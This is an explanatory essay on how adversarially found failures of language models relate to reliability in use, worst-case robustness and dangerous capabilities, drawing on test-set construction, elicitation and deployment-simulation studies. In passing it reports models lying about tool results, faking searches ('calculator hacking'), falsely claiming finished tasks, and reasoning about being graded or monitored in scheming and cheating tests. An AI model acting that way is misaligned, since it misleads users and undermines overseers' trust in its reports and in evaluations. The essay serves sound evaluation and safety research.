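# What adversarially found failures show about an AI model's reliability in use and its dangerous capabilities

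## What is an adversarially found failure, and what is it taken to show?

An adversarially found failure is an AI model's wrong or unwanted output on an input that somebody searched for, or kept, because the model fails on it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now get most routine questions right, so people who study their errors usually have to search for them. Researchers collect these failures as evidence about how often a model will err in ordinary use and whether it could help somebody cause serious harm.

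*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The model DeepSeek V3 was asked for the probability of getting at least 10 heads in 12 flips of a fair coin, given that the first two flips are heads. It correctly answered 7/128. The other ten flips must include at least eight heads, which happens in 56 of 1,024 equally likely sequences. When the researchers added a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, the model answered 7/32, which is four times too high.

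People draw two conclusions from results of this kind. One is that the model will fail its users, since real emails and spreadsheets contain plenty of details as irrelevant as the cats. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model solved a question about two people's ages until the testers added a line about somebody's father, and infers that the model's mathematical reasoning is "highly unstable". The other conclusion is that the model cannot reason. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, trace this view to a 2025 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who inserted irrelevant clauses into school maths problems, saw accuracy drop by up to 65%, and argued that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. People can easily go on to conclude that such a model is not capable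 enough to be dangerous. A single wrong answer about coins can therefore make a model seem both less reliable and less dangerous than it is.

### Ways of finding failures

A targeted search is any procedure, human or automated, that chooses test inputs by how likely the model is to fail on them. In the simplest version, people are rewarded for finding such inputs. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, describes test sets whose writers converse with a model in real time and try to come up with examples it gets wrong. The finished test generally contains only those examples. Bowman points out that if a model makes any errors at all, somebody can build a test of this kind on which it scores zero. A careful human annotator could also be made to score zero, because many language questions call for a judgement on which careful readers differ. Bowman accepts that these sets help researchers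 find a model's limits, but holds that absolute scores on them are meaningless as measures of what it can do.

Other searches start from a problem that the model has already solved and change the wording. Rajeev and colleagues took 2,000 maths questions, discarded the 382 that DeepSeek V3 got wrong, and had a second model rewrite each of the remaining 1,618 up to 20 times until V3 answered wrongly, which it did on 574 of them. About 114 of those rewrites also misled DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled competition problems in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the word order or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, without adding irrelevant facts. They told the model how to undo the scrambling. The leading commercial models mostly kept their accuracy,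 apart from Claude, which refused many of the scrambled prompts, while some freely downloadable models lost more than half of theirs.

In filtering, the tester runs the model on an existing collection of prompts and discards the ones the model gets right. Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, gave a model five attempts at each problem and kept only the problems it failed every time. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant (the safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI reports error rates on conversations it selected around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that these rates do not represent average traffic.

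Automated generators go furthest, because they adapt to the weaknesses of one particular model. Fu and colleagues had a language model guess which topics the failed problems shared and then write new problems on those topics. Accuracy fell from 77% on the original collection to 45% on problems about divisibility and modular arithmetic, though each new set held only 20 problems and some of the guesses led to sets on which the model scored 95%. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, define adaptive probing as a policy that picks the next test from the record of earlier passes and failures. Their program arranges the questions in a tree, each new question being a variant of an older one, and decides where to continue by giving every candidate the score

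p + β√(log N / n)

where p is the share of the candidate's variants that the model has failed so far, n is the number of variants tried from it, N is the number tried from its parent question, and β is a setting. The left-hand term pulls the search towards questions that have already produced failures, and the right-hand term towards those it has hardly explored. With starting questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the program reached an error rate of 47% against the model Grok-4.1-fast. That figure depends on the program's skill as well as on the model's weakness. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, who built an adaptive search for unsafe behaviour, caution that their results describe what the search discovers and give no estimate of how often failures occur in deployment.

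### Reliability, worst-case robustness and capability

A test may support a claim about a model's reliability, its worst-case robustness, or its capability. A failure that settles one of these claims can be almost irrelevant to another.

Reliability is an average over the deployment distribution D, where D(x) is the share of real interactions in which input x occurs. If f(x) is the chance that the model fails on x, the failure rate in use is the sum of D(x) × f(x) over all inputs. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. Turning a count of incidents into a rate also requires a record of exposure, such as hours worked or tool calls made.

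One found failure contributes one term to that sum. Suppose the coin question with its remark about cats made up one in ten million interactions, which is surely a generous guess. Even if the model got it wrong every time, the question would add only 0.00001 percentage points to the failure rate. A whole family of disturbances may also barely change the average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed long stretches of meaningless invented words in front of exam questions, and average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4. The effect on individual questions was often much larger. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by about 26 points on average across the worst-affected tenth of questions in one exam, while it improved on others. So a steady average doesn't guarantee that the model will handle any given question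 reliably, and one spectacular failure is poor evidence about the average.

Worst-case robustness is the claim that no allowed input fails, or in the notation above that f(x) = 0 for every allowed x. One genuine failure refutes it, however rare the input. The claim can be defended only by arguing that the input lay outside the allowed set, so the boundary of that set matters a great deal. Worst-case robustness is relevant when an opponent chooses the inputs or when a single failure would be ruinous. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score for a related reason, which is that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look good on average. Still, worst-case robustness is a very strong claim. Even the American aviation regulator's target,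 which the paper cites, allows one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

To say that a model has a capability is to claim that some reasonable way of using it succeeds. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do a thing just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", a word they define precisely for language models. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses a much weaker standard, counting a question as within a model's reach if the chance p of success on a single attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300. Which definition suits a case depends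 largely on whether the user can make many attempts and recognise a successful one.

On either definition, one failure refutes a capability only if every other reasonable way of using the model also fails. The coin problem falls far short of that standard. Rajeev and colleagues started from questions that DeepSeek V3 had answered correctly, so the model had already shown it could do the sum in every case where they later made it fail. Qu and Gomes reached a similar view by studying the internal processing of another model, Llama-3.3-70B. They traced the errors caused by irrelevant clauses to a single stage, where the model selects which operations to perform, and recovered about half of the lost answers by amplifying a few components, with no further training. Claude's refusals in the scrambling experiment are even weaker evidence of inability, since a model that declines to attempt a problem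 has not shown that it cannot solve it. The problems that Fu and colleagues kept, which the model had failed five times out of five, are better evidence. But a model that solves a problem three times in ten will still fail it five times in a row in about 17% of cases, and all five attempts used the same settings.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses an invented example to show that a model can become much less reliable without becoming less capable. The model gets four attempts at each of ten tasks, and at first it solves nine of them on every attempt. Conditions then get harder. In one version, the model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four, so it has lost the ability to do three tasks. In another version, it still solves each of the nine tasks on some attempts but none of them on all four attempts, so it has lost no ability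 but has become unreliable at all nine. The overall pass rate can be 60% in both versions.

### Faulty tests and undrawn ability

All of this assumes that the recorded failure belongs to the model. An artifact failure is one caused by the test, through a wrong answer key, rigid grading, broken tools or too small a budget, rather than by a limit of the model. When Rajeev and colleagues checked by hand the rewrites that had misled R1, only about 60% still had the meaning of the original question, and for the rest a different answer may well have been correct. A test can also cause failures through its token budget, which caps how much text, counted in word fragments called tokens, a model may read and write while working on a task, and so limits its computation. Golikov and colleagues marked any answer to a scrambled problem wrong if it reached a cap of 32,000 tokens, so it is unknown what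 a longer run would have produced.

A model may also fall short because nobody has drawn out what it can do. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, more computation or further training. Under-elicitation is testing with too little of that effort, so the model scores below what it could achieve. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, lists techniques such as giving the model a command line or choosing the best of several answers. It also cites research in which the gains matched those from five to twenty times more training computation.

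CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, had both faults. Its makers first reported a score of 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post of December 2025, reports that better elicitation raised the same model's score to 78%. The gain came from running it inside Claude Code, a different program for giving a model its tools and managing its steps. The makers then checked the remaining failures by hand. They found eight tasks on which the grading had rejected correct answers, some over tiny rounding differences, and one that nobody could complete because its dataset was no longer online. Correcting for these artifact failures raised the score to 95%, leaving only about 5 of the 58 points the model had at first seemed to lack. Claude Code did not help every model,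 however, as the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower with it than with the original set-up.

The first CORE-Bench score would have given a buyer who wants to automate data analysis a reason to wait. Such a mistake wastes money and time, but ordinary use tends to correct it because people who try the tool see it work. Bowman stresses a less obvious consequence. Operators who can see that a system works have little reason to trust researchers who told them it didn't, and may then ignore the same researchers' accurate warnings about harm.

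The mistake is more serious in a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could substantially help with serious harm, for example in cyber attacks or biology. Such a test needs a threat model, which states who would cause the harm, with what resources and by which steps, because this determines which ways of using the model count as reasonable. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. If the testers try less hard than the actor in the threat model would, they may wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. A developer may then release it without safeguards, and the mistake may only be discovered once someone has used the model to cause harm. So although a cautious buyer should take a found failure seriously, a cautious safety tester should doubt that it shows the model lacks the capability.

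Testers can also be too quick to dismiss a model's failures as spurious. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, advises testers to do some basic elicitation and then sort the remaining failures by whether further work would easily fix them. METR acknowledges that testers can underestimate a model by overlooking fixable failures, or overestimate it by dismissing real limits as spurious. An overestimate leads to unnecessary restrictions that harm the model's developer and users, though they can usually undo this harm.

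## Why is the failure rate from a targeted search not the failure rate in use?

The failure rate in use, the sum of D(x) × f(x) over all inputs, weights the model's chance of failing on each input by how often that input occurs in real use. Testers who search for failures use different weights. If S(x) is the share of their attempts that they spend on input x, the failure rate they record is the corresponding sum:

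failure rate in the search = Σ S(x) × f(x)

A model is equally likely to fail on a given input whether a tester or a user sends it. But a good search mostly tries inputs on which the model is likely to fail, whether or not users ever send them, so a model that rarely fails in use can fail nearly every time in the search. Testers can count on the two rates matching only if they choose inputs in the same proportions as users do.

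Suppose model A errs on 40% of requests to convert dates between calendars, which make up 1% of its use, and on 0.5% of everything else. Its failure rate in use is 0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00895, or about 0.9%. Model B errs only on certain garbled strings. It always fails on those, but they make up only one request in ten million, so its failure rate in use is 0.0000001. Testers could easily collect a hundred failures from each model, using about 250 calendar questions for model A and, once they had noticed the pattern, a hundred garbled strings for model B. Judged by the search alone, model B would look less reliable, because it failed on every attempt and model A failed on only 40%. In use, model A fails about 90,000 times as often as model B.

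The testers cannot tell from the failures alone how common each input is in use. They can look for similar inputs in records of real traffic, or reweight their results if they already know how common each input is.

The same model also has different failure rates for different users. Model A's failure rate is 40% at a firm whose staff ask only about calendars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make this point about conventional software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to use tests that represent one environment to predict its reliability in another.

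The search itself can shift D. If somebody publishes one of model B's strings and people start pasting it into one request in a thousand, model B's failure rate rises ten-thousandfold, although nobody has changed the model. Attackers shift D on purpose. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website on which people try to fool language models, and defends this design by arguing that the worst case is much more interesting than the average for critical systems that deal with people. That is a good reason to collect failures, but the collection doesn't show how often ordinary users will meet them.

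### Tests built from a model's own errors

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) measured the same model in ways that gave three very different error rates. The model's task was natural language inference, which means judging whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Paid writers received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misjudge. They could see the model's response to each attempt. One passage, from a late round of the project, describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model judged that it neither followed from the passage nor contradicted it.

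The first round targeted BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers put into the test set only statements that BERT had misjudged and whose labels other people had confirmed, so BERT scored 0%. Of all the statements that the writers tried on BERT, about 18% produced a confirmed error. On SNLI, an older set of questions that nobody had selected to fool a model, the same model scored 91.3%. BERT's error rate was therefore 100%, 18% or 9%, depending on how people had chosen the questions. None of these is a failure rate in use, since even SNLI is an artificial exercise.

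BERT's score of zero came from the kind of test that Bowman says someone could build against any imperfect model, or even a careful person. He adds that models closely resembling the target should also do very badly on it, whatever their ability. It is hard to dispute that the target's own score does not measure its ability. Such a test could realistically be built against a careful person too, because the right answer is often open to argument. Nearly 30% of the statements in the first round of Adversarial NLI seemed to fool BERT, but the checkers confirmed only about three-fifths of these as real errors. In the rest, the writer's label was wrong or at least open to dispute.

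Bowman's argument, however, leaves out how hard the writers had to work. When Nie and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model, the share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18% to 8%, and the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. These figures give some information about the models, and Kiela and colleagues propose the error rate against human opponents as a measure of progress. But it is still a rate over S, and it depends on the skill of the writers and the difficulty of the passages. Reporting only the score on the finished test omits even this information.

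Researchers who cite such tests often don't mention how the test makers chose the questions. Bowman found a paper that used results from Adversarial NLI to argue that language models ignore negation. Kiela and colleagues mention that GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, scored barely above chance on this test, and treat it as evidence that models were still far from human performance. This inference is better for GPT-3 than it would be for BERT, because the question writers had not targeted GPT-3 and so had not guaranteed it a score of zero. But the test still included only questions that an earlier language model had failed.

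Bowman calls it "underclaiming" to make the best systems look much less capable than they are. Citing old failures as if they were current has this effect. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that adding a sentence to a passage could mislead systems that answered questions about it. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary questions and 39 on a set of altered ones. By 2019 another model scored 69 on the altered questions, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

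Bowman accepts that hype also does harm, by encouraging people to deploy systems recklessly, but warns that underclaiming leaves people unprepared. In 2021, Bowman expected further progress to cause upheaval in education, medicine and law, and to make mass surveillance and misinformation far more effective. Preparing for this takes technical, social and political work, and researchers who refuse to acknowledge real progress will struggle to persuade anyone else to start. Bowman therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the testers set out to trick it or a similar model.

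### Ranking models by found failures

Defenders of these tests can reply that absolute scores hardly matter as long as better models score higher than worse ones. Bowman treats this as a largely separate issue, and the argument about zero scores does not settle it. A hard test might well be the best way to tell apart two strong models that both score 95% on everything else.

A test built from one model's errors is especially hard for that model. Suppose that two models each err on 10% of questions and that their errors are unrelated. On a test consisting of the first model's errors, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally accurate overall. In the second round of Adversarial NLI, people wrote questions intended to fool RoBERTa. RoBERTa scored 19% on the resulting test, while the weaker BERT, after training on the first round's data, scored 33%, which is about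 what guessing would give. On MNLI, an ordinary set of inference questions, the same version of RoBERTa scored 91% and BERT scored 86%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem with 18 models and four ordinary test sets. They used each model in turn as the adversary, the model used to identify easy questions. They converted every question into the adversary's internal representation, which is a list of numbers, and trained many simple classifiers on these numbers. They then discarded the questions that most of the classifiers got right and repeated the process on the rest. With the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45% on the remaining MNLI questions, although most had scored between 80% and 90% on the full set.

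The ranking of the models changed from one adversary to the next. When the adversary and the model under test came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places, and it never rose. The only models that did not fall were the weakest, which were already at the bottom. Some of the changes in ranking were probably noise, because on the two inference sets the strongest adversaries left all the models with scores between about 35% and 45%, close enough for a few questions to change a model's rank. On the other two sets, which tested common sense, scores mostly stayed well above chance and stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones. The filtering also favoured questions on which the original human annotators had disagreed, so the comparisons depended heavily on the most disputable answers.

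Phang and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in tests written by people. On the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored at about chance, the largest models did better, and RoBERTa fell well below chance. They had only two target models to examine, so they drew no strong conclusion. Still, it seems reasonable to use such tests to compare models only if they are all about equally unlike the target, which excludes the target itself and its close relatives.

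Test makers can target several different models at once so that the penalty doesn't fall on just one. Kiela and colleagues used two models with different architectures in their fourth round of inference questions. As Phang and colleagues point out, combining adversaries requires much more computation for their kind of filtering, and it doesn't address the disputed answers.

The penalty is a particular problem when developers compare a new model with the one it replaces. The test set in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant system card, for example, was built around the weak points of existing models. On a set like that, a new model can score better than the old one just by failing on different conversations.

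### When fixing found failures makes a system more reliable

Software engineers faced this problem long before large language models existed. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing from operational testing. In debug testing, testers look for failures so that programmers can remove the causes. In operational testing, they draw inputs at random, in the proportions they expect in use, and see which ones cause failures. Only operational testing gives a direct estimate of the failure rate in use. But most engineers believed that debug testing was better for making a program reliable, and the paper shows when this is true.

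They divide a program's failures into regions, each being the set of inputs that one fix repairs. Region i has a failure rate qᵢ, which is the chance that a random input from real use falls in it, and a detection rate dᵢ, which is the chance that a single debug test does. After T tests, the region survives only if every test missed it. This has probability (1 − dᵢ)^T, and a surviving region adds qᵢ to the program's failure rate. If the programmers repair everything the testers find, the failure rate they can expect afterwards is

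Σ qᵢ × (1 − dᵢ)^T

In operational testing, dᵢ equals qᵢ, so testers tend to find the most frequent causes of failure first. In debug testing, the order depends on their methods. Fixing a fault lowers the failure rate by qᵢ, however easy it was to find.

Suppose that one fault causes a failure once in 1,000 uses, but debug tests expose it only once in 100,000 tests. Fifty other faults each cause a failure once in ten million uses, but debug tests expose each of them once in 100 tests. After 1,000 debug tests, the programmers have almost certainly repaired all fifty, yet the expected failure rate has fallen by only about 1.5%. A thousand operational tests would hardly ever expose any of the fifty, but they would have a 63% chance of exposing the common fault, so the expected failure rate would fall by about 63%. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", because debugging appears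 to succeed but does no real good.

Debug testing does better than operational testing when the testers' hunches lead them to the faults that cause the most failures. In one of the researchers' examples, a program has one fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 uses and nineteen that each cause one once in 10,000, for a total failure rate of 0.29%. The debug testers are good at finding the first fault and very bad at finding the others. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.226% with debug testing and 0.250% with operational testing. Operational testing catches up after about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, the expected rate is down to 0.07% with operational testing but has levelled off at 0.19% with debug testing.

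The choice of method matters more because some faults cause failures far more often than others, as data that Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984 suggest. Hatton's *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (2001) summarises the study as finding that about 2% of faults caused most of the observed failures, while a third of all faults caused failures so rarely that in practice they never appeared. Littlewood and Strigini report that in large systems about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005) describes Adams's data as errors that customers reported between 1975 and 1980, and applies the fraction of one third to the reports instead of the faults, so its exact meaning is a little uncertain. Customers could encounter such rare faults only because so many machines ran the software. With 5,000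 machines running all the time, a given fault would cause an error about once a year.

With faults this unequal, the first fixes bring most of the improvement in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average running time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Fixing rare faults can even make a program worse. Hatton cites evidence that one correction in seven was faulty, and a new fault may cause failures far more often than once in 5,000 years.

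Developers usually fix a language model's failures by training it further on the ones testers have found, and it is hard to predict how many similar failures this will also fix. If training on a hundred calendar failures made model A as reliable with calendars as with everything else, its failure rate would drop from about 0.9% to 0.5%. If the model learned only the answers to those hundred questions, users would notice almost no difference. With model B, even a perfect repair would prevent only one failure in ten million requests.

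Nie and colleagues found that BERT's score on the first-round test of Adversarial NLI rose from 0% to 44% after it trained on data from that round. The test questions were new to it, so it had learned more than a list of answers. But part of the rise is probably an effect of selection, because the questions were chosen after one particular trained copy of BERT got them wrong, and a different copy would have made somewhat different errors. The training made almost no difference on ordinary questions, where BERT's accuracy stayed at 91.3% on SNLI and fell from 86.7% to 86.3% on MNLI. Phang and colleagues cite other experiments in which training on found failures helped models with other adversarial tests but made them worse on questions from unfamiliar sources. They also cite better results from training over many successive rounds.

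Searching has a clear advantage when failures in use are already very rare. Testers sampling typical requests would need about ten million, on average, to see model B fail once. Frankl and colleagues note that debug testing is then the only hope of improving the system further. But testers may not look in the right places, and even if they do, their results cannot show how reliable the system has become.

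## When do found failures predict errors in ordinary use?

A search for failures cannot show how reliable a system is, but the failures it finds might still help forecast errors in use. The most direct test is to use them to forecast a new model's errors before release, then compare the forecast with what the model does afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports such a test, which compared forecasts based on found failures with forecasts based on ordinary conversations.

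### Two forecasts for the same models

Williams and colleagues call their own method deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove details that could identify the users, and cut each conversation off just after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. Another language model grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lies about what a web search returned, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. For GPT-5.4, the grader found hateful content in about 25 of every 100,000 simulated replies. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found hateful content in 39 of every 100,000. In the earlier formula, D is estimated from the old conversations and f from the new model's replies.

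The rival forecast came from Challenging Prompts, a set of real users' prompts on which OpenAI's earlier models had misbehaved. To forecast whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common, the researchers checked whether the new model failed on more or fewer of these prompts than its predecessor. To forecast a rate, they used the equation

log q = α log x + β

where x is the share of Challenging Prompts in a category that a model fails, q is the model's rate of that misbehaviour in use, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit three earlier models. With only three models to fit, the estimates were bound to be rough.

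The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out enterprise customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Challenging Prompts existed for only nine of the 20 categories, all of them types of forbidden content, so the researchers could compare the two methods on 27 changes (nine categories over three upgrades). They worked out the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. They fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although the model was already in use and they had revised their method once.

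In 13 of the 27 cases, the rate in use rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7, about as often as a coin toss would. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where every model had failed 0.0% of the prompts, so the set gave no direction. Without these three cases, the gap narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Among the 14 smaller changes, Challenging Prompts did slightly better, with 9 right against 8.

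Challenging Prompts were a poor guide to how common each misbehaviour was. For GPT-5.4, the results in six of the categories were:

| Category | Share of Challenging Prompts failed | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

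The model failed more often on the prompts about violence than on those about sexual content, but in use, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common. The failure rate on the prompts was about 1,200 times the rate in use for violence and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single conversion factor would predict one rate from the other. Safeguards may account for some of the gap, because according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company runs these prompts on the model without the live product's extra protections.

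A new model can handle practically all the known problem cases and still fail nearly as often in use as the old one. For non-violent wrongdoing, which means help with crimes that involve no physical violence, GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the known problem prompts and GPT-5.4 failed 0.0%, but the failure rate in use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

Simulation gave the better estimate of GPT-5.4's rate in 6 of the 9 categories: all four whose rate had changed at least 1.5-fold and two of the other five. This evidence for simulation is weaker than in the original analysis, where it gave the better estimate in 8 of the 9. The researchers corrected that analysis after seeing the outcomes, when they found a mistake in how they had calculated the forecasts from Challenging Prompts.

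Simulation was also compared with the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Many rates changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a forecast of no change is hard to beat in those cases. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, simulation was closer in 8. It did best on lies about tools, which GPT-5.2 had told in 65 of every 100,000 replies. Simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 207.

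The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had carried out a search. Simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been off by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the system they used to simulate replies and the live one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for the actual forecasts.

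The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary conversations are better than found failures for predicting large changes in how often a model misbehaves. It is weaker evidence that found failures are useless for this, because it tested only one set of prompts on closely related models from one company.

### Public conversations and a targeted audit

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat. This public dataset contains a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models write a new last reply for about 100,000 of them. WildChat was a usable but less accurate substitute. For the three models that Williams and colleagues examined, predictions were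 off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

The forecast errors were about 37 times as large in six categories that mostly concern work with tools, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to work in the background. People in 2023 rarely gave chatbots such work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages. So even a forecast that involves no search for failures can be inaccurate if its inputs come from a different kind of use than the one it predicts.

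Sheahan and Carroll also found the best evidence for targeted tests. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way, and ranked the models by the share of bad replies. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, an automated auditor developed at Anthropic that generates long conversations to draw out deception, assistance with misuse and other serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and both put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

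Sheahan and Carroll suggest that a model that behaves well in ordinary conversations may also tend to behave well under pressure. Their more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score may depend largely on everyday faults, such as made-up facts or giving in too readily to users. In that case, both methods measure general quality and neither provides much evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Either way, the agreement is about the order of the models, not how often they fail. It may also be easier to rank models from different companies and generations than to predict whether hateful content will become more common from one GPT-5 model to the next, the sort of question that Challenging Prompts often got wrong.

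### Whether the model recognises the test

A failure found in testing may also be absent from ordinary use because the model behaves differently when it identifies a situation as a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. It did the same for between 98.9% and 100% of the records in each of six groups of conventional tests, which included coding tasks, competition maths and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. The model seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

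A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for thoughts about how people might grade or monitor it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of the scheming scenarios and 76% of tests designed to tempt the model into cheating. They appeared in only 1.5% of competition maths questions, although the model could identify practically all of those questions as tests. Recognition is therefore a serious reason to doubt that behaviour in an invented scenario, good or bad, will recur in use. It is probably only a minor reason to doubt that a wrong answer to a maths problem will recur.

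It cannot explain the poor forecasts from Challenging Prompts, because real users wrote those prompts.

### How a failure reaches ordinary users

The OpenAI study compares whole collections of prompts. A tester who has found one particular failure needs to know how many others like it users will meet. Let T be the set of all inputs on which the same cause produces the failure. If a service handles N messages a day, the expected number of failures from this cause is

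N × D(T) × f(T)

where D(T) is the share of messages that fall in T and f(T) is the average chance of failure on them. A found failure shows only that T contains at least one input. The product can still be large because the trigger is common in ordinary messages, because one cause affects very many different inputs, because N is enormous, or because somebody who wants the model to fail can decide which inputs it receives.

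#### Triggers that occur naturally

A trigger is natural if users produce it without anyone looking for it. Typing errors, irrelevant details and long conversations are examples. The zigzag texts that Golikov and colleagues gave their models are artificial, because hardly any user would write one.

Messages from patients are a good source of natural triggers, since worried people write in many different ways. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains 800 versions of medical cases, ranging from formal clinical summaries to chatty messages. A language model changed the wording but not the medical content. The changes swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the patient sound unsure, or added colourful language. People then gave 7,200 answers to three yes-or-no questions about treatment, and language models gave 28,800. The human answers are important because a patient's tone may reasonably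 affect a doctor's judgement too, so a model that changes its advice when the tone changes has not necessarily made a mistake.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares models with clinicians on messages altered in the same ways. On one of its treatment questions, with the patient's gender removed, clinicians were right 80.6% of the time, Llama 82.4%, GPT-4o 81.8% and DeepSeek 49.7%. People often describe a symptom without mentioning their gender, so real patients could easily encounter errors like DeepSeek's. This is true whether or not the missing gender caused the errors, because bad advice is no better for the patient if DeepSeek also gives it on the original message.

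Even when a failure's trigger occurs naturally, finding the failure doesn't show how often it will happen in ordinary use. *The MedPerturb Dataset* used 50 messages for each combination of alteration and source, but real patients are unlikely to write in these styles equally often. It also excluded pregnancy and conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, where the patient's gender may matter most.

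The remarks about cats that misled DeepSeek V3 are a borderline case. Irrelevant remarks are common in real messages, but most seem harmless. For nearly two thirds of the questions that Rajeev and colleagues used, none of 20 rewrites produced a wrong answer, so "irrelevant remarks mislead the model" is too broad a description of their finding. A user's irrelevant remark is a single attempt that nobody selected for its ability to mislead the model.

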